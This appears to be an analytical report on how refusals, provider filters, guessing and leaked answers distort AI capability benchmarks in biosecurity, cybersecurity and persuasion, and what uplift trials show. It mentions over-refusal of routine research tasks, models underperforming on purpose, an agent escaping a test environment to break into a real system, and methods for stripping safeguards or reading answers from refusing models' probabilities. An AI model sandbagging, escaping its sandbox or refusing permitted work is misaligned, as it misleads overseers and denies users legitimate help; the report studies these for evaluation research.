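A filter that screens requests must decide before the model starts work, so it may have little information besides the wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* tested how well this works on two kinds of task for biology agents. The 61 routine tasks come from published research but often contain alarming words, such as "toxin" in a task related to making antivenom. The 46 red-team tasks sound ordinary but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each combining a model with software that let it use tools.

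Refusals and blocks together stopped between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, depending on the configuration. The rate was higher for the routine tasks in nearly every configuration. The providers' filters caused most of these stoppages. GPT-5.5 itself refused only 4% of the routine tasks, but its provider's filter blocked another 40%. If a test of biology ability used those tasks and counted every unattempted one as a failure, GPT-5.5 could score at most 56%.

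Across the 16 configurations, refusal rates for routine and red-team tasks had a correlation of 0.91. *BioSecBench-Refusal* takes this as a sign that the same surface wording triggered refusals in both. But some routine tasks carry some risk, and developers can reasonably disagree about which ones a public chatbot should carry out.

Ability can also distort a measure of caution, because an agent that accepts a red-team task may be careless or may not know enough biology to notice the hazard. The framing of the request matters too. When the researchers asked one GPT-5.5 configuration to judge whether the routine tasks were acceptable, rather than carry them out, the model itself rejected 20% and the filter again blocked 40%.

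*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controlled the wording more tightly. It used 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that kept the task the same but changed the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or either a toxin or a protein from a more strictly regulated organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

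The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for models that Weidener and colleagues accessed through Anthropic's service. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 78 after adjustment for the small number of models. Of these refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, so the researchers attribute the difference to the service rather than to the models themselves.

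Even a general instruction placed before the prompt can change how often a model refuses. Weidener and colleagues tested several such instructions on five of the models, using 36 prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

They also found that nine of 18 leading models sometimes gave partial help with reservations on the riskiest prompts. A yes-or-no count of refusals misses this behaviour. On a capability test, a grader would probably give such an answer a low mark, as if the model didn't know the rest.

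### Safeguards that change over time

SecureBio's benchmark *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. Fifteen experts wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts, of which 249 concern catastrophic misuse, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit, and 144 are harmless. SecureBio thinks models should decline the first two kinds for general users but answer the harmless prompts. The researchers gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models and counted refusals and blocks together.

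Models declined between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the high-risk prompts. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the harmless prompts that the strictest models declined were about topics close to the dangerous ones. Testers look for proxy questions in those same areas, so a cautious model may lose more points on a proxy test than on a general biology test.

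Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run. The table gives the percentage of high-risk prompts that each model declined.

| Model | First run | July run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 |

In the first run, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but in July almost all of them did. Google had probably added a filter, which wouldn't have changed what the model knew, but a test of its hazardous knowledge that counted blocks as wrong answers could have shown a large fall in ability. To track a model over time, testers therefore need to record when and how they accessed it, and to rerun older models alongside new ones.

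BioTIER measures whether a response contains what the user asked for, but not whether it is correct. A weak model that confidently gives wrong instructions scores the same as a strong model that gives accurate ones, so DeepSeek-V3.1's low rate doesn't show that its answers would help anyone. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists scoring response quality as a planned improvement.

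A model's rank on BioTIER also depends on which other models its developer includes in the comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam a score of 64.6% on the high-risk prompts, second among 13 models. At least 16 of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested scored higher.

### Is caution a single trait?

If caution were a single stable trait, a tester could measure it separately and adjust capability scores for it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this idea in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They analysed the answers of up to 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the differences between models, while a single factor explained 47%.

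HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward models for refusing harmful requests, ranked models very similarly (correlation 0.89). Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. Averaging these benchmarks would partly cancel out the difference between strict and permissive models. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01).

None of the eight benchmarks measured scientific knowledge, so the study can't show that strictness is independent of the abilities that a biology or cybersecurity test measures. In an online summary, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they named the factors based on which benchmarks went together, and that the names need more validation.

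Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found that HarmBench alone measures more than one tendency to refuse. They fitted statistical models to the results of 81 AI models on 398 questions and checked how well each statistical model predicted held-out results. The best one with a single scale had a prediction error of 0.322. One with separate scales for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258.

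The researchers also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse. The two groups still got different results on a handful of questions, a pattern called differential item functioning by developer. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models on the narrower scales. The study included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, so it can't rule out real differences between the companies' safeguards on particular subjects.

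The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because benchmarks can rank models similarly overall even if the questions within each benchmark depend on several tendencies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used only 296 HarmBench questions, about as many as remain when the 100 copyright questions are removed, so one of the three scales may have been missing from their data.

Models differ in which requests they refuse as well as how often. When Marshall and colleagues analysed refusal patterns on BioTIER, how often models refused accounted for 61% of the variation. Another 10% reflected whether models refused mainly practical requests or conceptual ones too, and Anthropic's models were more likely to refuse the conceptual ones. Two models with the same overall refusal rate could therefore lose very different numbers of points on a knowledge test, so a tester can't correct for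 refusals by adding the same amount to every score.

### Measuring knowledge despite refusals

The most direct remedy is to turn off the outside filters and test a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse. Developers can do this themselves. In its assessment of the 5.1 models, for example, Anthropic compares Claude Mythos 5.1, the version without Fable's extra safeguards, with Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tests. Outsiders usually can't repeat such tests unless the developer arranges secure access.

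Training a model not to refuse can also change its ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of removing safeguards from models that anyone can download, and one did more damage to the quality of ordinary answers. A low score from a model with its safeguards removed might reflect that damage. Testing the unrestricted version of a downloadable model is still more realistic, because users can remove the safeguards too.

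The toolkit's other method gets an answer from a model that would have refused. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol before it writes one. For example, a model facing a four-option question might give a 90% probability to words that begin a refusal, 5% to the letter B, and less to A, C and D. In normal use it would almost certainly refuse, but the toolkit compares only the four letters and records B, the most likely of them.

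This method works only for multiple-choice questions, and only if the tester can see the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. It can't help when an outside filter blocks the question. It may also underestimate models that do best when they reason at length, because it takes their answer before they have written anything. When a model is nearly certain to refuse, the small probabilities left for the letters may be a poor measure of its knowledge.

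Dombrowski and colleagues relied on WMDP partly because models rarely refused its mostly harmless questions. This was reasonable for the Llama and Qwen models they studied, but it may not work for newer systems with strict filters. Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 declined nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

### Recording what happened to each question

A tester who can't get an unrestricted model can still record why each question has no scored answer. Ali and colleagues kept refusals, missing responses, technical failures and scored answers in separate categories. Tests of systems with external filters also need a category for filter blocks, and those of systems with a fallback model, such as Claude Fable 5, need another for that model's answers.

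Without agreed categories, studies count the same event differently. Marshall and colleagues record a refusal when a model returns an empty answer and no visible reasoning. *BioSecBench-Refusal* counts a run with no usable output as not blocked, and about 10% of its 5,136 runs produced none. Liu and colleagues count a run of ABC-Bench as a refusal if the provider's filter returns an error, or if the agent cites safety and submits nothing or only a partial answer. Because they combine these cases in a single rate, readers can't separate the filter's blocks from the agent's refusals.

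Even with complete records, testers have to decide whether to combine knowledge and willingness in one score. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy on WMDP by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. They compare this product before and after removing safeguards, and call the difference the safety gap. The gap grew with model size for Llama and Qwen models.

The same product can hide an important difference between two models. A model with 80% accuracy that complies 10% of the time gets 8%, and so does one with 40% accuracy that complies 20% of the time, but the first would become much more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. The calculation also assumes that accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions carries over to the open-ended requests that the model agrees to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues had 1,111 open-ended requests but released no answers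 to them because the answers could help an attacker, so the toolkit can't be used to check this assumption directly.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model separate scores for hazardous knowledge, resistance to repeated attempts to obtain harmful help, and harm. The harm score combines how often the model does not comply and how useful its harmful answers are when it does. For 12 commercial models tested on chemistry and biology, correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. These figures are imprecise with so few models, but they give little reason to substitute one score for another.

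Jin and colleagues also separated explicit refusals from requests that the service silently dropped, which made up 78.6% in the most extreme case. Their method still leaves some distortion. They define knowledge as what a model discloses when asked directly, so a cautious model can get a low knowledge score. The language model that graded responses also gave scores 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, and Jin and colleagues use its grades only to rank models.

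### Guessing, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance

Refusals and blocks usually lower scores, but guessing raises them. A model that knows the answers to 20% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 40%. Clues in the options can raise the score further, as *Deep Ignorance* found with WMDP. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues treat multiple-choice results as an upper bound on what a model could recall without seeing the options. Points gained by guessing can offset points lost to refusals, so a plausible total doesn't rule out either problem.

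A model may also have memorised published questions and answers, or may find them online during the test. This inflates scores on the retained set more than on the withheld set, because only the retained questions are public. If the model then does worse on the withheld questions, testers may wrongly conclude that hazardous questions are harder. Adding new, unpublished questions on the retained topics would help testers determine whether the gap comes from difficulty or from access to the answers.

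A model may also do badly on purpose, which testers can sometimes detect because it fails easy questions while passing harder ones.

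## Do scores on harmless tasks predict hazardous capability?

Even a score unaffected by refusals, blocks and lucky guesses measures only performance on the questions in the test. To treat it as evidence about a hazardous capability, a tester has to assume that a model that handles harmless material well will handle hazardous material well too, and that good answers will help someone do the work. Limited evidence mostly supports the assumption that harmless and hazardous questions give similar scores. There is much less reason to think that good answers lead to successful laboratory work.

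### The withheld questions in WMDP

The most direct evidence is still a comparison by Li and colleagues, who found similar scores on WMDP's published biology questions and the 122 withheld ones. Their revised paper reports this comparison for only one model, Zephyr-7B, before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether scores on the two sets correlate. Two results from one model can't establish a correlation, because a straight line fits any two points. A proper test would need many models with different levels of biology knowledge.

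Both scores fell after unlearning, but this is weak evidence of a link between them. The method also removed knowledge of introductory virology, so it would probably have lowered scores on any questions near the material it targeted. The fall therefore shows that the two question sets cover related subjects, which was already likely because the same project produced both from the same threat models.

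The result from before unlearning is imprecise because so few questions were withheld. In the revised paper, the model scored 63.7% on the published questions. If it scored the same on the withheld ones, its accuracy on similar material could plausibly be from 55% to 72%. Narrowing the margin of error to three percentage points would take nearly 1,000 withheld questions.

The two sets also share a format. If the longest option is often correct in the withheld questions, as it is in the published ones, some of the agreement between scores on the two sets reflects how people wrote the options.

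The comparison is some evidence that the withheld questions weren't far harder for a small model, but it provides none about questions that nobody wrote, such as new ones on releasing pandemic pathogens.

### Comparing harmless and restricted biology tests

In SecureBio's tests, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every human specialist who took the Virology Capabilities Test, the more hazardous Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, or the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. This model, at least, did well on both less hazardous and more hazardous questions.

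It is harder to tell whether the pattern holds across models, because models refuse more questions as the hazard increases. Claude Opus 4 refused just over half of the molecular biology test and over 90% of the pathogen test. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its external filter switched off, and the model refused only 0.1% of the pathogen questions. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test. Opus 4 may have answered only the least hazardous tenth of the questions, so its high score is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest.

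Even tests from one organisation can rank strong models differently. GPT-5.5 had the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the Virology Capabilities Test. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 open-ended questions about very rare expert knowledge, it scored 53.2%, behind three other OpenAI models. The best of these, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 63.2% on the questions it answered. All three refused about 16% of the questions, so the ranking might have been different if they had answered them all.

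Results from human participants also suggest that hazardous subject matter makes little difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had several language models with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks. The sets ranged from Humanity's Last Exam to the pathogen test. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The study describes the pathogen test, where accuracy rose about fourfold, as the most extreme case. (An average of 4.16 can't exceed the largest increase, so the study presumably calculated the two figures differently.)

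The models' advantage therefore didn't shrink when the questions became more sensitive. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without the models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks, usually one each. A few participants also found questions from two of the public tests online. The true uplift on each test could be quite different from the estimate.

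### Predicting whether a proxy will work

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting which harmless tasks are valid proxies from how closely they resemble the hazardous target task. The paper considers a proxy valid if its uplift predicts the uplift on the target, where uplift is people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it.

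Experts would first rate both tasks on 18 features, such as their complexity, the amount of biology they require and the scale of harm they could cause. A formula combines the ratings into a similarity score, S, and a second formula converts that into a probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁S)))

β₀ sets the probability for tasks with no similarity, and β₁ determines how fast it rises as similarity increases.

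In the paper's worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The similarity is 0.78 and the predicted probability is 0.88.

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they made up the ratings and assumed the values of β₀ (0.75) and β₁ (1.59), so none of these numbers comes from an experiment. With those values, a proxy with no similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid, and one with a similarity of 1 would have a 91% chance. Most of the 88% therefore comes from the assumed value of β₀.

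The ratings also show how a similarity score can hide the most important difference between the two tasks. The tasks differ by at most 0.2 on each of the 14 features that describe their thinking, subject and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on all four features that describe risk. A standard similarity measure that weights all the features equally would give them a score of 0.90. That score would be reasonable if hazard didn't affect how much a model helps, but the tester is trying to find out whether it does.

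The paper sets two different standards for a valid proxy. The main text suggests that a proxy should achieve an R² above 0.25, meaning that it explains more than a quarter of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. The appendix sets a weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25, which with a single predictor explains only about 6% of the variation.

Suppose uplift on hazardous tasks has a standard deviation of 1. A tester who guessed the average every time would have a typical error of 1. A proxy that barely met the appendix's standard would reduce that error to 0.97, and one that barely met the main text's standard would reduce it to 0.87. Neither proxy would help much in deciding whether to release a model.

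Researchers would have to measure uplift on both the proxy and the target for many pairs of tasks to replace the assumed values with real ones. But a proxy is meant to avoid measuring the target. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first showing that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, then extending the findings to less similar ones. If all the tasks in the first stage are harmless, researchers would still be assuming that the findings extend to hazardous ones. A few authorised teams could test that assumption by measuring uplift on some restricted tasks in private.

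Even those measurements could be unreliable. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. Four gave no numerical result, and only one has public data. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one evaluation of drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon, and 1.5 in another. If one model's uplift varies that much on what appears to be the same task, researchers would need large trials to tell a good proxy from a bad one.

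### From virology questions to laboratory work

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That summer, the non-profit Active Site ran a trial of whether such a model could help a novice do the work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes the o3 result as the background to this trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had no safety filters switched on, so the filtering that distorts many benchmark scores did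 not affect this trial.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues treated the middle three as the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit from the models, and the difference is far too small to suggest that they reduced success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the internet group's observed rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling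 of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. People with language models also got further through the procedures. A larger share of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

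The table compares results for models available in mid-2025. A ratio above 1 means people did better with the models, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | o3 alone against experts | Better than 94% of experts |
| Plan to acquire a bioweapon | People with and without Claude Opus 4 | Ratio of 2.5 |
| Eight sets of computer-based tasks | Novices with and without several models | Ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
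| Typical laboratory task | Novices with and without several models | Ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Core laboratory sequence | Novices with and without several models | Ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The studies used different people and scoring methods, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. A ratio also can't rise as far when people do well without help. In the trial, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio for that task was about 1.25 and couldn't have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. That limit can't explain the result for the core sequence, where the internet group's low success rate allowed a ratio of up to 15.

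These results also make it harder to predict uplift from benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to past trials. But models of roughly the same generation produced a large uplift on computer-based tasks and at most a modest one in the laboratory. A regression that used only benchmark scores would have to predict the same uplift in both settings.

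### Why good answers helped so little

Many people expected hands-on skill to be the obstacle. Laboratory workers rely on tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos can show a technique instead of just describing it.

But the participants did best at growing cells, a task that seemed to depend heavily on this kind of knowledge. More than half of those without AI models learned to do it, even though nobody trained them. Hong and colleagues say that this high success rate challenges the assumption that such skills require a mentor. Assembling DNA proved much harder, and part of that work takes place on a computer.

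Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models were partly responsible for the lack of uplift. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to select the right pieces from a supplied collection, which requires analysing sequences but no manual skill.

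The original analysis may have overstated how often poor laboratory technique caused failures in the model group. It counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, of whom only 12 made the correct products, a success rate of 21% for the laboratory step. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that just 33 people used the right ones in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate was 41%.

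The difficulty of that step is probably between the two figures. People who chose the right pieces may have been more careful in general, so the others might have done worse in the laboratory even with good advice. The analysis also covers only the group with models, so it can't show whether people without models made fewer mistakes at the computer.

Still, it changes what the trial implies about benchmarks. A written test could catch wrong advice about which pieces to use, but it couldn't have predicted the failures if clumsy hands had caused them all. The models' high scores on expert questions evidently didn't guarantee good advice to novices on a related problem.

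One likely reason is that experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks. They know the technical terms and include the relevant details, while a novice may leave out the most important fact. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A benchmark could test for this with little extra work by giving models the same problem twice, once in an expert's words and once in a novice's. The gap between the scores would help show how much the original benchmark overstates the model's usefulness to a beginner.

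People may also fail to use good advice. In the computer-based study, models alone often outperformed novices who had access to models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 22% for experts, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. The novices had used older models, so this comparison exaggerates how much they failed to use the models' abilities. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

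### The laboratory trial was also a proxy

The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial produced a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. They worked in an equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and completed the steps as separate tasks. Succeeding at every task would not show that a participant could carry out a biological attack.

These simplifications could have raised or lowered the estimated uplift. Ho and Berg warned before the results appeared that a laboratory study could overestimate uplift if its proxy task was too simple or if it provided infrastructure that an attacker would struggle to get. It could underestimate uplift if it ended too soon or if its participants were less determined than real attackers. Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks and didn't let them study the tasks outside their sessions, restrictions an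 attacker wouldn't face.

The choice of novices matters too. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit on the cell task, but they recruited only people with little experience, so the trial couldn't show how much trained biologists would benefit.

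Even an accurate measure of laboratory uplift would not directly measure risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial to accompany only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, but a plausible one, because an attacker must also want to cause harm, get materials and avoid being caught.

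The forecasters' predictions for the trial itself are a reason for caution. In a survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had put success on the core sequence at 27% with models and 12% without. Both figures were too high, and so was the ratio between them.

Newer models might produce a different result. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Liu and colleagues found that leading models match or exceed experts on ABC-Bench, which includes designing DNA fragments that will join together. These findings make a larger uplift likely, but that is again a prediction from performance on a computer. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so 1.42 should not be used as an estimate for them.

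### What biology benchmarks still reveal

Before the trial, Ho and Berg argued that a low score on a biology benchmark is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge probably can't help much, while a model that has it may still fail to help for many other reasons. The trial supports their point about high scores.

Leading models now rarely get low scores, so developers can seldom use such scores as reassurance. In 2025, Ho and Berg found that scores on most public biology benchmarks were already close to the maximum. Benchmarks still made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

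Some questions are also poor substitutes for the problems an attacker would face. In ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench set, models must find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make in practice, and point out that an attacker could read the correct version.

Ho and Berg took two objections from sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism especially seriously. Written tests barely measure physical skill or whether an attacker could get access to a suitable laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial tested physical skill directly, but it provided the laboratory and so did not address access. Ho and Berg suggested that developers might repeat such trials, perhaps every six months. That would be expensive, but one trial of mid-2025 models is a weak basis for judging all later models.

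They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but didn't rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. After the trial, the danger from mid-2025 models looks smaller than it did from their benchmark scores alone. There is still a case for precaution with newer models, especially since wrong advice seems easier for developers to fix than a lack of manual skill.

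### Simulated networks in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a harmless task can be much closer to the hazardous one than it can in biology. A simulated network can run the same software as a company's network and have the same weaknesses, so an agent that breaks into it has carried out a real attack on a target nobody depends on. Biologists have no equivalent, because a dangerous virus is still dangerous when it is grown in a secure laboratory.

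The reversed rankings in Meta's comparison suggest that questions about hacking are a poor substitute for practical tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting cybersecurity uplift from a mix of general programming tests and exercises in breaking into systems, which seems more promising than using knowledge questions.

The designers of a simulation usually plan at least one route to the target, while a real network may have no usable route or several that nobody knows about. Real defenders may also notice an intruder and disconnect a machine halfway through the attack. An agent that succeeds in an undefended simulation might fail against an alert company, and one that fails to find the planned route might still break into a badly maintained network with easier weaknesses.

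Testers can reduce this uncertainty by varying the simulation, for example by running an agent against the same network with and without active defenders and reporting both success rates. If the rate falls from 60% to 10% when defenders respond, the 60% figure is a poor predictor of success against well-guarded companies, though it may still apply to organisations that don't monitor their networks.

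When an agent leaves a test environment and breaks into a real system, as happened in 2026, the incident proves that the agent could get past that system's defences, with no need to argue that test tasks resemble real attacks. One break-in doesn't establish a success rate, because the agent may have failed to enter many other systems or found one that was unusually easy to enter.

Incidents in which AI models break into real networks are most useful for checking the tests. If a model did badly on simulated networks and then broke into a well-defended real one, the simulations probably underestimated it. If it had done well on them, the incident supports using them as proxies. An absence of incidents is much weaker evidence, because most agents never get a chance to attack a real system and victims may not notice every intrusion.

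### Persuasion and donations

The harm in persuasion often comes from the aim rather than the technique. A tester can ask a model to persuade people to donate to a charity, then measure how much they give. This is more informative than asking whether they agree with the charity, because people can agree without giving any money. The amount donated can serve as a proxy for the model's ability to get strangers to hand over a modest sum after a conversation, which is also what many fraudsters want.

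Persuading someone to donate to charity is a poorer substitute for persuading them to do something they believe is wrong. Most people already approve of giving to charity, so the model may only have to get them to act. A recruiter for a violent group usually has to overcome much stronger resistance and may spend months doing it. A test based on one conversation about donations could therefore overestimate how easily a model would succeed at recruitment.

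The same test could underestimate what a fraudster might achieve. Researchers have to protect their participants, so they may forbid the model from threatening people or inventing an emergency. A fraudster would have no such limits, and could target lonely or confused people instead of a random sample.

Testers could estimate part of this difference without asking anyone to do harm by asking some participants to support a cause they like and others to support a lawful cause they oppose. Suppose a model raises the share who donate by 20 percentage points when participants like the cause but only two points when they oppose it. Its success with the first group would then tell testers little about how well it persuades reluctant people. If the increases were 20 and 17 points, there would be more reason to worry that its skill carries over to harmful aims.

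## How can withheld content be tested without publishing it?

A proxy task always leaves some doubt about how a model would perform on the hazardous task it replaces. Testers can reduce that doubt by running the withheld questions in private, and companies, non-profits and governments already do this. Their arrangements differ mainly in who can see the questions and the results.

### Private questions held by an outside organisation

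A non-profit can write sensitive questions, keep them private, and use the same questions to test models from many companies. SecureBio does this in biology, and Meta's report lists three of SecureBio's tests as private. Scores from a shared test are easier to compare than scores from tests that each company writes for itself.

Writing the questions is affordable. Li and colleagues' WMDP cost about $55 per published question. Questions as hard as SecureBio's probably cost more, and the holder also has to store them securely.

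The main weakness is that one organisation picks the topics, writes the answers and grades the models, so outsiders learn about a flaw only if the organisation reports it. SecureBio reports, for example, that its human specialists often answered only part of a test, and that the one specialist who beat GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio had answered just two questions.

Testing a model that runs on a company's servers also exposes the questions to that company, which could store them or train on them. The holder of the questions therefore needs a contract that forbids both.

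A government agency can hold the test data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will grade models in selected areas on data exclusive to its programme.

### Classified testing by governments

A company can't write a proper test of nuclear weapons knowledge, because much of that knowledge is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for Anthropic in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

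After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless, and tested the classifier on invented prompts. The NNSA then checked whether the labels were right.

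The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300 prompts, so the test may have included only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

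The test also covers only part of what the NNSA knows, because the NNSA could share only some of its knowledge and Anthropic generated the test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. The 94.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic detects prompts that touch on whatever was too secret to share. The figure measures detection of dangerous conversations, and neither Anthropic nor Axios gives a score for what Claude knew about nuclear weapons.

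Classified testing has since spread to other subjects. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed testing in classified settings. The following month, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. Developers take part voluntarily, and the government shares its assessments with them and with researchers "as appropriate".

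Secrecy then extended from the questions to the results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported in June that officials had told CAISI to remove the May announcement and to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

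In November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research. An Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart.

There are good reasons to keep nuclear or hacking questions secret, but the case for also withholding a total score and its margin of error seems much weaker, especially since CAISI used to publish assessments.

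### Vetted access to models without safeguards

A private test still underestimates a model's capability if the model refuses the questions or a filter blocks them, so developers sometimes give trusted testers a less restricted version. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's external biology filter switched off. It ran its tests and had three experienced virologists and microbiologists question the models for about 22 hours.

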